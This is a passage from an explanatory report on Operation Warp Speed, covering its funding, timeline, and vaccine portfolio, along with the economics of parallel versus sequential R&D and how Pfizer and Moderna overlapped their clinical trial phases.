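# Operation Warp Speed and Buying Research Speed with Parallel Investment

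## What Operation Warp Speed was and how vaccines are normally developed

Operation Warp Speed was a US government programme to speed up the development, manufacture and distribution of vaccines and treatments for COVID-19. The Trump administration announced it on 15 May 2020. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and a second a week later. Nobody had developed a vaccine so quickly before.

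Operation Warp Speed spent public money so that steps companies usually take one after another could happen at the same time. This is a resource-for-time trade, meaning that it brings a result sooner while still requiring the same evidence to accept it. Keeping the evidence requirement the same matters as much as the speed, because a government can also get a vaccine sooner by asking for less proof.

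### The usual sequence

*Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, describes the traditional process stage by stage. In the laboratory, researchers first choose a target on the virus, which for COVID-19 was the spike protein that lets the virus enter human cells, and design a candidate, meaning a vaccine still under test. They then test the candidate in cell cultures and animals. In a challenge study, for instance, they vaccinate mice, hamsters or monkeys, expose them to the virus and see whether they fall ill. Animal results predict human ones imperfectly, but they provide some evidence that a candidate is safe enough to inject into people. Before the first human injection, the company notifies the FDA, which has 30 days to object.

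Trials in people have three phases. Phase 1 usually involves fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, and investigators watch for side effects as they raise the dose. Phase 2 involves a few dozen to several hundred people and gives a first indication of whether the vaccine works, while also identifying common short-term side effects. Phase 3 involves hundreds to thousands of people. Some receive the vaccine and others a placebo, and investigators count how many in each group catch the disease. Vaccine efficacy is the proportional reduction in cases in the vaccinated group compared with the placebo group. If 100 people fall ill in the placebo group and 5 in a vaccinated group of the same size, efficacy is 95%.

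The company then uses those results to apply for a licence. FDA reviewers examine the manufacturing process as well as the trial data, so the company must already have made some vaccine. Saad Omer of the Yale Institute for Global Health told reporters for NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021) that manufacturers usually ramp up production right after approval, so building or converting factories adds a further delay at the end.

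Estimates of how long this takes vary widely. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, a review article, gives more than ten years from the choice of a target to approval. An August 2020 Department of Defense chart, *Operation Warp Speed Accelerated Vaccine Process*, puts the typical process at 73 months and the accelerated one at 14. Any estimate of the time the programme saved therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and the 73-month figure comes from one of the two departments that ran the programme.

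### Why companies take the steps in order

Two vaccine companies told GAO that they carry out development phases one after another partly to limit their financial risk. Each phase is expensive, especially the later ones, and the company uses its results to judge whether the next phase is likely to succeed. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, a study of health research during the pandemic, also explains that developers like to see strong early evidence before they pay for the large trials that regulators require.

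To illustrate how much money this caution saves, suppose a Phase 2 trial costs $20 million, a Phase 3 trial costs $200 million, and half of all candidates fail in Phase 2 (these figures are invented). A company that waits for the Phase 2 result pays for Phase 3 only half the time, so it spends an average of $120 million per candidate. A company that commits to both trials at once spends $220 million every time, which is $100 million more on average, but it avoids the months of waiting.

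*The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* makes the same point using investment theory. A company that develops a vaccine in stages holds "real options" to expand, postpone or abandon the project at each stage. It gives up those options if it runs the stages at the same time. The paper also warns that an accelerated project can lose time as well as money, because a failure in an intermediate step can send it back several steps. It argues that working under such pressure makes failure more likely.

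Part of the usual delay comes from companies' financial caution. A company that would bear the whole loss if a vaccine failed has good reason to wait, but a government facing a pandemic may reasonably prefer to pay. Committing money before anyone knows whether a product works is called spending "at risk," and Warp Speed moved much of that risk from the companies to taxpayers.

### Who ran the programme and what it promised

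The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense ran Warp Speed jointly, under Health Secretary Alex Azar and Defense Secretary Mark Esper. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, was chief adviser. General Gustave Perna, who had commanded the Army's supply organisation, was chief operating officer. The HHS agencies involved included the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and conducts medical research, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop products for health emergencies. The Department of Defense provided contracting staff and logistics.

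The FDA's position was more delicate, since it had to judge the vaccines that the programme was paying for. The June edition of HHS's fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020) listed the FDA among the partners, but a later edition left it out. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, publicly maintained that his agency was an independent regulator, separate from the operation.

*Maintaining Warp Speed*, a policy paper on emergency medicines, reports that vaccine developers preferred Operation Warp Speed's central control to the more fragmented arrangement that preceded it, because named leaders could decide on a product and release the money for it at once. The developers received some of that money, so their approval is only modest evidence that the structure served the public well.

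Officials narrowed more than 100 vaccines in development to 14 and eventually backed six companies. HHS promised to keep every step of the usual process but run steps simultaneously, which it said "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk."

The target for vaccine doses changed over time. The target in the 15 May announcement, excerpted in KFF's *President Trump Discusses U.S. Efforts To Develop COVID-19 Vaccine*, was "substantial quantities" of vaccine by January 2021. At the launch that day, Slaoui predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020. By June the official goal was to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021. In the later edition of HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, the figure was still 300 million, but only the "initial doses" were due by January, a much easier goal to meet. In *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, his testimony to a Senate committee,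 Perna (2021) described the goal as tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 and enough to vaccinate 300 million people by the middle of 2021. With two-dose vaccines, vaccinating that many people would take about 600 million doses.

### What it cost

By 31 December 2020, the two departments had obligated about $13 billion to the six vaccine companies, according to GAO's *The Funding*. An obligation is a binding commitment to pay, whether or not the money has been paid yet. The departments committed about $8.8 billion of this through "other transaction agreements", contracts that are generally exempt from federal procurement law. Officials could tailor these agreements to each company, but GAO had earlier warned that using them risked reducing accountability and transparency.

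Other totals differ because they cover different spending and end on different dates. Congress had directed almost $10 billion to the effort by June 2020, mostly through BARDA and NIH. The programme's budget had grown to about $18 billion by October, and *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* gives "more than $18 billion" for development and advance purchases. The budget was the money available to the programme, including for treatments, whereas the $13 billion covers only commitments to vaccine companies. Almost $2 billion more went to antibody treatments by the end of the year.

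The total kept rising as the government ordered more doses. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), a second audit, found at least $20 billion obligated for vaccines by 14 March 2021. Perna told the Senate that contracts for the whole operation, including treatments and supplies, came to more than $31 billion. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* gives $29.2 billion for vaccine purchase orders alone, which probably includes later orders. The most useful figure for the period in which the first two vaccines were authorized is $13 billion.

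### From genome to authorization

The January dates below come from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, and most of the awards and trial starts come from the log in the HHS fact sheet.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the genome of the new coronavirus |
| 13 January | The company Moderna and NIH settle the design of their vaccine |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives the Moderna vaccine in a Phase 1 trial |
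| 30 March | HHS announces $456 million for Johnson & Johnson's candidate |
| 16 April | HHS offers Moderna up to $483 million |
| 15 May | The administration announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 22 July | HHS agrees to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine wins authorization |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer both begin Phase 3 trials |
| 31 August | AstraZeneca begins its large Phase 3 trial |
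| 22 September | Johnson & Johnson begins its Phase 3 trial |
| 9 November | Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech announce their first efficacy results |
| 11 December | The FDA authorizes the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine |
| 14 December | Vaccination of the American public begins |
| 18 December | The FDA authorizes the Moderna vaccine |

The first vaccine authorization came 335 days after the virus's genome was published. The administration announced the programme 125 days after publication, more than a third of the way through that period, although companies were already receiving federal money in March. Moderna's vaccine went from Phase 1 to Phase 3 in 19 weeks. Perna compared this with the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic, when researchers took 12 months to get from Phase 1 to Phase 3 even though they already had preclinical data.

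In December the FDA granted an emergency use authorization (EUA), which permits temporary use of an unlicensed product during a declared emergency. The legal standard is lower than for a licence. It must be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, and its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. For COVID-19 vaccines, the FDA went beyond this minimum and asked for at least one well-designed Phase 3 trial that clearly showed safety and efficacy.

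The FDA accepted a shorter period of safety observation. GAO notes that a licence application typically includes at least six months of safety data after the last dose, while the December decisions rested on a median of about two months. The FDA reasoned that most adverse events appear within six weeks of vaccination, and it expected the companies to continue their trials and apply for full licences later. The months saved here came from a change in the regulator's initial requirements, not from extra spending.

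### Results against the goal

Both vaccines showed about 95% efficacy in their Phase 3 trials, far above the FDA's minimum. The programme met its scientific goal within seven months of its launch.

Supply fell short of the forecasts. Under their contracts, Pfizer and Moderna were expected to supply 55 million doses by the end of 2020, according to NPR, far below Slaoui's figure of a few hundred million. In November Azar was still forecasting 40 million, which officials then cut to 20 million, according to the watchdog group American Oversight. By the end of the year they had allocated more than 20 million doses to states and other authorities but had delivered only about 14 million, according to the military news service DVIDS. In testimony two months later, Perna put the number delivered at more than 20 million, which fits the number allocated better than DVIDS's count of deliveries. By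 the end of December, fewer than three million people had received an injection.

By 31 January 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, meaning these had passed quality checks and were ready to ship. GAO calculated that this was 32% of the 200 million due under contract by the end of March. It was 21% of the original goal of 300 million by January. Output then rose steeply, and GAO counted 226 million doses released by 29 March, with a recent average of 24 million a week. At that pace, the total would have reached 300 million in the second half of April.

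The programme fell short of its early forecast, which John Avellanet, a manufacturing consultant, called "a fantasy" in an interview with NPR. Slaoui answered that he had been repeating the project's goal, and that the planners needed aggressive timelines even though they knew they might miss them. He has a point about the planning, since factories that start early can produce useful quantities even if they miss the target, and deliveries of both vaccines did begin within 24 hours of authorization. His defence is weaker for the public forecasts, because state officials had to plan clinics around numbers that kept changing.

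The name Operation Warp Speed went out of official use on 20 January 2021, when the Biden administration took office, though the partnership between the two departments carried on. It had gained its time by five methods:

- funding several candidates at once, so that the failure of one would not send the whole effort back to the start;
- overlapping the phases of the clinical trials, so that a later phase could begin while an earlier one was still running;
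- planning interim analyses, which are looks at the results before a trial ends, at points and by rules fixed in advance;
- manufacturing at risk, with factories producing doses before the trials had shown whether the vaccine worked;
- guaranteeing purchases, so that a company with a successful vaccine could be sure of a buyer.

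## Running several approaches in parallel: what it costs and when it saves time

Funding several vaccine candidates at once is a parallel strategy, in which a project tries several approaches simultaneously and needs only one to work. In a series strategy, it tries one approach and turns to the next only if that one fails. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, mainly by studying American weapons programmes. They found that a parallel strategy usually costs more and finishes sooner, though sometimes it is also cheaper.

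### What counts as a resource-for-time trade

A resource-for-time trade saves time by spending more than the cheapest plan would, without changing the evidence required. Other ways of saving time can look similar from outside, such as asking for less evidence, as the FDA did when it accepted a shorter safety follow-up.

A project can also save time by skipping a step. The leaders of the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) recounts that by November 1942 they had decided to go directly from research to full-scale production, with no pilot phase. They gave up whatever a pilot phase would have taught them. In a resource-for-time trade, the project still carries out the step but pays to do it at the same time as something else.

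A better method can shorten a task. GAO notes that the vaccine technologies in Warp Speed's portfolio do not require growing the coronavirus, which shortened development and avoided the danger of handling it. Earlier research made this possible, and officials could not have bought that research in May 2020. Hiring more people for a task is closer to trading money for time without changing the tests, but each extra person helps less than the one before.

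Testing several candidates in parallel does not lower the standard of evidence if each has to pass the same trial, but it does raise the chance that at least one worthless vaccine will pass by luck. If six candidates are worthless and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one will pass is about 14%. This risk was negligible for vaccines that prevented 95% of cases, because luck cannot plausibly produce such a result in a trial of 30,000 people. It is more serious in any field where the successes are marginal.

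### The time-cost curve

In a 1962 book on weapons development, the economists Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer drew a curve relating a project's expected duration to its cost. Over most of its range, finishing sooner costs more. The curve is convex, so each further month saved costs more than the last. Scherer reviewed and extended the theory in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011).

Peck and Scherer described three ways to finish a project sooner by spending more. A manager can assign more skilled people to the project, start a test before an earlier one has yielded all its useful information, or support several approaches in parallel so that at least one succeeds as early as possible.

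How fast a project should go depends on the benefits waiting at the end. Suppose that the project finishes at time T and costs C(T). From then until the planning horizon H it yields benefits at a rate v(t), which the planner discounts at the rate r. The best finishing time maximises

∫ v(t)e^(−rt) dt − C(T), with the integral running from T to H.

Finishing one month earlier adds a month of benefits but raises the cost. The planner should therefore keep speeding up until saving another month costs as much as a month of benefits is worth, or −C′(T) = v(T)e^(−rT). Larger benefits justify spending more to finish sooner.

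Getting a vaccine sooner is worth a great deal in a pandemic. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021), a study of how governments should buy vaccines, put the loss of world output at about $500 billion a month, in addition to 300,000 deaths a month. The $13 billion that the United States had committed to vaccine companies by the end of 2020 is less than one day of that lost output. This comparison overstates the programme's value, since a vaccine does not end the losses at once and most of them fell outside the United States. But even if saving a month was worth only a twentieth as much to Americans, it would have been worth about $25 billion, almost twice what the government had committed.

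General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted at an informal meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He was right that speeding up a slow project can save money, because a project has to pay for its staff and buildings every month. Peck and Scherer had allowed for this "overhead effect" by drawing a stretch of their curve of cost against time on which longer projects cost more. A manager on that stretch can save both time and money, but once the project has reached its cheapest duration, shortening it further costs extra.

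In a 1967 mathematical analysis, Thomas Marschak, an economist at the RAND Corporation, found that parallel approaches could produce the convex curve that Peck and Scherer had drawn, but that there could be important exceptions.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

In a RAND memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Richard Nelson (1959) recommended running projects in parallel during the early, cheaper stages of development. Two years later he published a numerical example, which Scherer reproduces, where the faster plan was cheaper.

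An air force wants a new fighter aircraft and does not know which of several designs is best. It can build and fly a prototype of any design for $10 million in 20 months, and the test flights reveal whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good and a 60% chance of being poor. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes 20 more months. A poor design can still become a working fighter, but finishing it costs another $100 million and takes 50 more months.

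With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = $90 million. The expected time is 20 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 50) = 58 months.

Now suppose the air force builds n prototypes at once and then develops one good design. It has to settle for a poor one only if all n are poor, which happens with probability 0.6ⁿ. The expected cost is 10n + 50 + (50 × 0.6ⁿ) million dollars, and the expected time is 40 + (30 × 0.6ⁿ) months. The last column of the table adds Nelson's price for delay, $1 million for every month the project takes.

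| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster, on average, than building one. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of ending up with a poor design from 60% to 36%. A poor design adds $50 million to the bill, so the second prototype saves the air force an average of 0.24 × $50 million = $12 million, which is $2 million more than it costs. It also saves an average of about seven months.

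A third prototype cuts the chance of a poor design by a further 14.4 percentage points. That saves $7.2 million, which is less than the prototype costs, so from this point the air force is paying for speed. The third prototype costs about $650,000 for each month it saves, the fourth $2.2 million and the fifth almost $4.8 million. Nelson assumed that a month was worth $1 million, so he concluded that three prototypes were best. An air force at war might value a month at $3 million, in which case it should build four.

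Building a second prototype saves money because a prototype costs little compared with the mistake it helps to avoid. If each cost $15 million instead of $10 million, building two would cost more overall than building one. Nelson therefore recommended parallel paths when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which alternative is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. DuPont's search for nylon fits this description. The company made 81 related compounds in 1934 and took only five into further experiments.

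### When to try one approach at a time

Nelson compared parallel plans only with a single attempt. Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out the series strategy, and calculated its cost. In that strategy, the air force builds one prototype and develops the design if it is good. If the design is poor, the air force abandons it and builds a prototype of another. If it reaches a third prototype, it develops that design whether it is good or poor.

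The air force always pays for the first prototype. It needs a second 60% of the time and a third 36% of the time, so it spends an average of $19.6 million and 39.2 months on prototypes. It ends up with a poor design only if all three are poor, which happens 21.6% of the time, so final development costs an average of $60.8 million and takes an average of 26.5 months. The total averages $80.4 million and 65.7 months.

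The series strategy, building prototypes one at a time, is cheaper than any of the parallel plans. Compared with building three at once, it gives the same chance of finding a good design, costs $10.4 million less and takes about 19 months longer. Between these two plans, the air force should build one at a time if saving a month is worth less than about $540,000. Schriever's claim is therefore true of a badly designed slow plan, in which the air force builds one prototype and has no second chance, but false of a slow plan that allows second and third attempts.

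Trying approaches one at a time suits projects with modest benefits, and Scherer observes that small-scale university research usually proceeds this way. It also works better when each attempt teaches researchers something that improves the next, because a team that launches every approach at once cannot use those lessons. However, parallel teams can learn from one another while they work, which favours running them together.

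Many projects do best with a mixture of parallel and sequential attempts. In one of Scherer's calculations, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, as in the early screening of molecules for a new drug. An attempt costs $1,000, and success brings in $25,000 a year. If researchers run all the attempts in the first year, the most profitable plan is 108 attempts, with a 66% chance of at least one success. If they spread the attempts over up to four yearly rounds and stop when one succeeds, the most profitable plan allows for up to 264, with a 93% chance of success. The expected time rises from 1 year to 1.92 years. A second round raises profits substantially, but a third or fourth adds little.

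Trying approaches one at a time also depends on knowing which to try first, and the Manhattan Project shows how unreliable that judgment can be. In May 1942, officials were supporting five routes to the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they took four of them into production. The ranking of the routes by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separating uranium with centrifuges was among the favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and officials cancelled the plant less than a year later.

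The Manhattan Project's managers also combined approaches, using both gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Lenfle argues from cases like this that managers need not pick a single winner, since they can combine approaches or add new ones as they go. Nelson's calculation omits this benefit because it counts only the one design that goes into final development.

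### The vaccine portfolio

Warp Speed's leaders planned to support eight vaccines, two on each of four platforms. A platform is a vaccine technology that developers can reuse for different diseases. An mRNA vaccine uses tiny particles of fat to carry genetic instructions into human cells, which then make the coronavirus's spike protein. Viral-vector vaccines, which use a harmless virus to carry the instructions, make up two of the platforms. In one, the virus cannot multiply; in the other, it can, so it reaches more cells. A protein vaccine contains the spike protein itself, usually with an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

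Candidates had to meet three other criteria. They needed good results from animal studies or early human trials. They had to be able to enter Phase 3 between July and November 2020, and their makers had to show that they could produce more than 100 million doses by the middle of 2021. These criteria limited the portfolio to fast candidates and would have excluded an excellent vaccine that needed two more years.

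Perna told the Senate that this variety protected the programme against failures of safety, efficacy, manufacturing or scheduling. It also allowed officials to choose the most suitable vaccine for different groups, such as older people or children. By August 2020 the government had announced deals for six candidates, and Slaoui and a colleague wrote that two more would soon enter trials, according to BloombergQuint's *Operation Warp Speed Hedges Bets on Different Vaccine Platforms*. Those two never joined the announced portfolio. In January 2021 GAO still counted six candidates on three platforms, none of which used a carrier virus that can multiply. A table by the Congressional Research Service (2020) does list one small award of $38 million to the drug company Merck and the non-profit developer IAVI for a viral-vector vaccine in Phase 1. Merck abandoned that vaccine in January 2021.

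In the table below, the funding figures for Pfizer and Moderna come from HHS and the others from the Congressional Research Service.

| Candidate | Platform | Federal support to mid-December 2020 | What became of it in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorized in December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $4.1 billion | Authorized in December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.46 billion | Authorized in February 2021 |
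| AstraZeneca–Oxford | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Never authorized, though many other countries used it |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Authorized in July 2022 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | $2.07 billion | Never authorized |

The four candidates that did not win authorization in 2020 account for about $6.3 billion, nearly half of the $13 billion total. That is roughly what the government paid to insure against the failure of the mRNA vaccines. The estimate is probably too high, because Americans did receive the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and, later, Novavax's.

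Additional successes had value even after the first, because no single company could quickly supply everybody and the vaccines differed in useful ways. Pfizer's required a freezer at −60°C or colder for long-term storage, while Johnson & Johnson's needed only one dose and kept for at least three months in an ordinary refrigerator. In Nelson's example, by contrast, a second good fighter design is worth nothing because the air force needs only one. Scherer found that the case for parallel approaches is stronger when additional successes have value of their own.

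Warp Speed departed from Nelson's advice in one respect. He recommended running many projects while they were cheap and dropping some as better information came in. Officials did cut a field of more than 100 candidates to six on early evidence, but they then paid for several to go through the most expensive stages at the same time. Only the large losses from delay can justify this spending.

### The chance that at least one works

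Suppose each candidate has the same chance of success, p, and succeeds or fails independently of the others. All n candidates fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 30%, then two candidates give a 51% chance, four give 76%, six give 88% and eight give 94%. The second candidate adds 21 percentage points and the eighth adds less than three.

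But vaccine candidates do not fail independently. All six of Warp Speed's candidates trained the immune system to recognise the same spike protein. If immunity to the spike had not protected people, all six would have failed. Using several platforms protected the programme against problems with delivering the spike or manufacturing the vaccine, but not against choosing the wrong target. The portfolio contained no vaccines made from whole killed virus, which expose the immune system to other viral proteins as well. Making them requires growing large amounts of the virus, which is slower and more dangerous, so the programme's preference for fast platforms reduced the variety of its candidates.

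Ahuja and colleagues modelled this shared risk in layers. In their model, a candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels, and a problem at one of the higher levels sinks every candidate below it. Success also requires the company to manufacture the vaccine on a large scale within months. They drew on expert opinion and historical data for these assumptions, which date from August 2020:

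- a 90% chance that nothing about the virus would defeat every vaccine;
- an 80% chance that nothing would defeat a whole platform, for viral vectors, proteins and other technologies they considered established, falling to 60% for mRNA and 40% for DNA vaccines;
- an 80% chance that nothing would defeat a narrower group within the platform, such as mRNA carried in fat particles;
- a chance for the individual candidate of 14% before human trials, 23% in Phase 1, 32% in Phase 2 and 50% in Phase 3.

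A candidate's overall chance of success is the product of the four probabilities. For an mRNA vaccine in Phase 3, it was 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 22%. For a viral-vector or protein vaccine at the same stage, with 0.8 in place of 0.6, it was about 29%. That 0.8 is questionable for viral vectors because GAO classed non-replicating ones, like mRNA, as a platform never used in a licensed vaccine. But Johnson & Johnson had won European approval for an Ebola vaccine made this way.

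In this model, the chance of at least one success depends heavily on how correlated the candidates' failures are. Suppose there are six candidates, two on each of Warp Speed's three platforms, and assume for simplicity that all have reached Phase 3 and that each pair belongs to the same narrower group. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 84%. With the shared risks included, it falls to 74%. If all six used the same established platform and belonged to the same group, it would be 57%, so spreading them over three platforms adds about 17 or 18 percentage points. No number of candidates could raise the chance above 90%, because the model includes a 10% risk that no candidate will work against the virus.

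Companies left to themselves may not try enough different approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, analysed two rivals in a research race where the winner takes most of the reward. If both succeed, society gains little from the second success, but each rival still gains from the chance of beating the other. Each therefore undervalues approaches that are likely to work when the other's fails, and the two choose projects that are too similar. A single funder can correct this by reserving places for different platforms, as Warp Speed did.

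### How many candidates to fund

RAND's economists concluded in the 1950s that the benefit of extra approaches falls rapidly beyond three or four. But in the main calculation by Ahuja and colleagues, the best portfolio for the United States contained 27 candidates, more than four times as many as Warp Speed announced. The difference comes from factors that Nelson and Scherer had identified. Each candidate was more likely to fail than to succeed, delay was extraordinarily expensive, and several successes would supply more doses than one. The calculation also includes the value of building factories before the trials end.

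Much of the benefit came from the first candidates. With half the budget, the American portfolio would shrink to 18 candidates but keep 84% of its expected benefits. The best number of candidates also depends on the price of manufacturing capacity. It fell to 12 when the economists raised that price from $10 to $40 for each course of vaccine per year.

The figure of 27 may be too high. The economists acknowledge that their model ignores what a government could learn from earlier candidates before paying for later ones, which is the main advantage of funding them in series. They also assume that the government can find enough worthwhile candidates and run them all at the same speed. Each of the dozen or more extra Phase 3 trials would have needed tens of thousands of volunteers.

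The economists also tested what would happen if candidates within the same narrow group were more likely to fail together. The best American portfolio grew from 27 candidates to 30, which they attributed to the greater need to diversify. But some of the growth must come from higher assumed odds of success. They doubled the chance of failure for the group and halved it for the individual candidate, intending to leave the overall odds unchanged. These adjustments actually raise a Phase 3 candidate's combined chance of passing both levels from 40% to 45%, and they raise it by more for early candidates.

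By January 2021, Ahuja and colleagues thought the model's assumptions looked "modestly pessimistic". They had expected several failures, but only one vaccine with substantial investment had definitely failed. The University of Queensland had developed it, and the Australian government had agreed to pay $1 billion for it. The developers abandoned the vaccine during clinical trials because it caused people to produce antibodies that made standard tests wrongly show HIV infection. The economists suggested that the world had been lucky, or that they had underestimated either the chance of success or the correlation between candidates.

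These explanations are hard to distinguish with the available evidence. Candidates that share a target and a platform tend to succeed or fail together, so the success of both mRNA vaccines is weaker evidence than two independent successes would be. The economists also note that most of the world's candidates never reached a useful scale in time, which they define as failure. One example from Warp Speed's portfolio is Sanofi and GSK's vaccine, which was still in early trials in December 2020.

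The government could have funded only Pfizer and Moderna and still had its first two vaccines in December 2020, but officials could not have known this in the spring. Even in August, Ahuja and colleagues rated mRNA below the viral-vector and protein platforms, so a government that tried platforms one at a time, starting with the most promising, would have left mRNA until later. The United States authorized its first viral-vector vaccine ten weeks after Moderna's, and the first protein vaccine followed 16 months after that.

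## Overlapping the phases of a clinical trial

Funding six candidates protected the programme against the failure of any one of them, but each vaccine still had to go through a series of trials. The companies shortened that series by overlapping its stages, starting a stage before the previous one had produced all its data. A company that does this knows less when it commits to the next stage, so it is more likely to give thousands of volunteers the wrong dose or the wrong vaccine. Overlap need not lower the standard for authorization, because the final trial still has to provide the same evidence.

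Some of the time saved came from shortening the gap between trial phases. Officials at one company told GAO that they might normally spend six months reviewing Phase 2 data before starting Phase 3. For their COVID-19 vaccine they took three weeks, which saved about five months without removing a phase. GAO did not separate how much of the usual six months is spent on analysis and how much on waiting for meetings and budgets, so it is unclear how much scrutiny the company gave up.

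### Three forms of overlap

A company can combine several phases under one protocol, the written plan for a trial. It sets the rules for moving from one part to the next in advance and does not have to design and launch a new trial each time. It can also run separate trials at the same time.

Companies can also overlap phases by running animal studies alongside human trials. At least half of Warp Speed's companies told GAO that they had not finished certain animal studies of safety and efficacy when Phase 1 began. Some of these studies were still running in January 2021, when the public was already receiving two of the vaccines. *A Review of the Progress and Challenges of Developing a Vaccine* notes that Moderna released its mouse data after its first human results. The mouse study looked for signs that the vaccine might make a later infection worse, a serious concern, and found none. Moderna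 may have had these results when human testing began, even though it published them later.

The companies also reused safety data from earlier vaccines on the same platform. One had more than ten animal toxicology studies of its platform, none of which had raised a safety concern, and it concluded that it did not need separate ones for COVID-19. Reusing data is less clearly a trade of resources for time than the other methods are, because the company skips the animal study instead of running it later. It relies on the old vaccine being similar enough to the new one, and on research that somebody paid for years earlier.

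### Pfizer and BioNTech's combined trial

Pfizer and BioNTech combined all three phases in a single trial, and the first volunteer entered it on 29 April 2020. The protocol, Pfizer's *A Phase 1/2/3, Placebo-Controlled, Randomized, Observer-Blind, Dose-Finding Study*, assigned 195 people to 13 Phase 1 groups of 15. In each group, 12 people received a vaccine and three received a placebo. The groups differed in age, dose and which of two vaccines they received. One vaccine carried instructions for the whole spike protein, and the other for only the part that attaches to human cells.

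Phase 1 had its own safety checks. When staff first tried a new vaccine or dose, they could inject no more than five people on the first day. They watched them for at least four hours and waited at least 24 hours before injecting anyone else in the group. A committee of Pfizer employees then reviewed at least a week of safety data before allowing a higher dose. Volunteers aged 65 to 85 could start only after younger adults had tolerated the same dose or a higher one. If any volunteer had a serious illness that the vaccine might have caused, Pfizer would pause that vaccine at every dose.

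Pfizer acknowledged in the protocol that it did not have enough data to validate its starting dose by experiment. It chose 10 micrograms (µg) based on laboratory and animal studies of the same kind of RNA carrying instructions for proteins from other viruses, such as influenza. In response to early results, Pfizer dropped two other vaccines it had planned to test, added a 20 µg dose, and added and later removed a 50 µg dose. It chose 30 µg of the whole-spike vaccine for the large trial.

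Before starting the large trial, Pfizer needed satisfactory safety and antibody results from people who had received both doses. It judged the two vaccines on data up to 14 days after the second dose, according to its *Final Analysis Interim Report* (2020). The combined Phase 2/3 part, with a planned enrolment of about 44,000, began on 27 July, 89 days after the first volunteer entered the trial.

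The first 360 volunteers in Pfizer's trial made up Phase 2. Statisticians analysed their side effects up to a week after the second dose and their antibodies up to a month after it. A data and safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who can see which volunteers received the vaccine, reviewed the results, and Pfizer submitted them to regulators. Enrolment could continue meanwhile, and the same 360 people also counted towards the Phase 3 result.

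Counting these people in both phases did not weaken the evidence of efficacy. They were randomly assigned to receive either a placebo or the same vaccine at the same dose as other participants in Phase 3. The statisticians who knew the assignments worked separately from the staff running the trial, who did not know them.

Pfizer gave up some early safety information by starting its trial of thousands of people before it had the Phase 2 results. In Phase 1, only 24 people received the chosen vaccine at the chosen dose, not counting volunteers in a parallel BioNTech trial in Germany. If a side effect affects one person in 100, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 21% among 24 people and about 84% among the 180 people vaccinated in Phase 2. Pfizer's Phase 2 safety data ran to 2 September, and the laboratory finished the antibody tests on 12 October, 11 weeks after the large trial began.

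Pfizer could learn very little from phase 1 about whether vaccination might make COVID-19 worse, as had happened with vaccines against other viruses, including dengue, because few of the 195 volunteers were likely to catch it. In the large trial, a team that knew who had received the vaccine therefore reviewed severe cases as they arrived. Enrolment would stop if the vaccine group's share of severe cases was so high that chance would produce such a split no more than 5% of the time. Five severe cases, all in vaccinated people, would have been enough, since chance would produce that split only about 3% of the time.

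### Moderna's overlapping trials

Moderna's vaccine went through three separate trials that overlapped. NIH ran Phase 1, and the first volunteer received an injection on 16 March. In July Moderna (2020) announced interim results from the trial's original 45 volunteers, all aged 18 to 55, who had received 25, 100 or 250 µg. Everyone whose blood researchers tested had produced antibodies that could block the virus. At 100 µg, average levels of these antibodies were higher than in people who had recovered from COVID-19.

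Phase 2 began at the end of May and assigned 600 people in equal numbers to a placebo, 50 µg or 100 µg, as *Immune response to SARS-CoV-2 after a booster of mRNA-1273* describes. This design was well suited to showing whether the lower dose would be enough. But on 11 June Moderna announced that it had already chosen 100 µg for Phase 3, using the Phase 1 results. Phase 2 had been running for 13 days and its two injections were 28 days apart, so nobody in it had yet received a second one.

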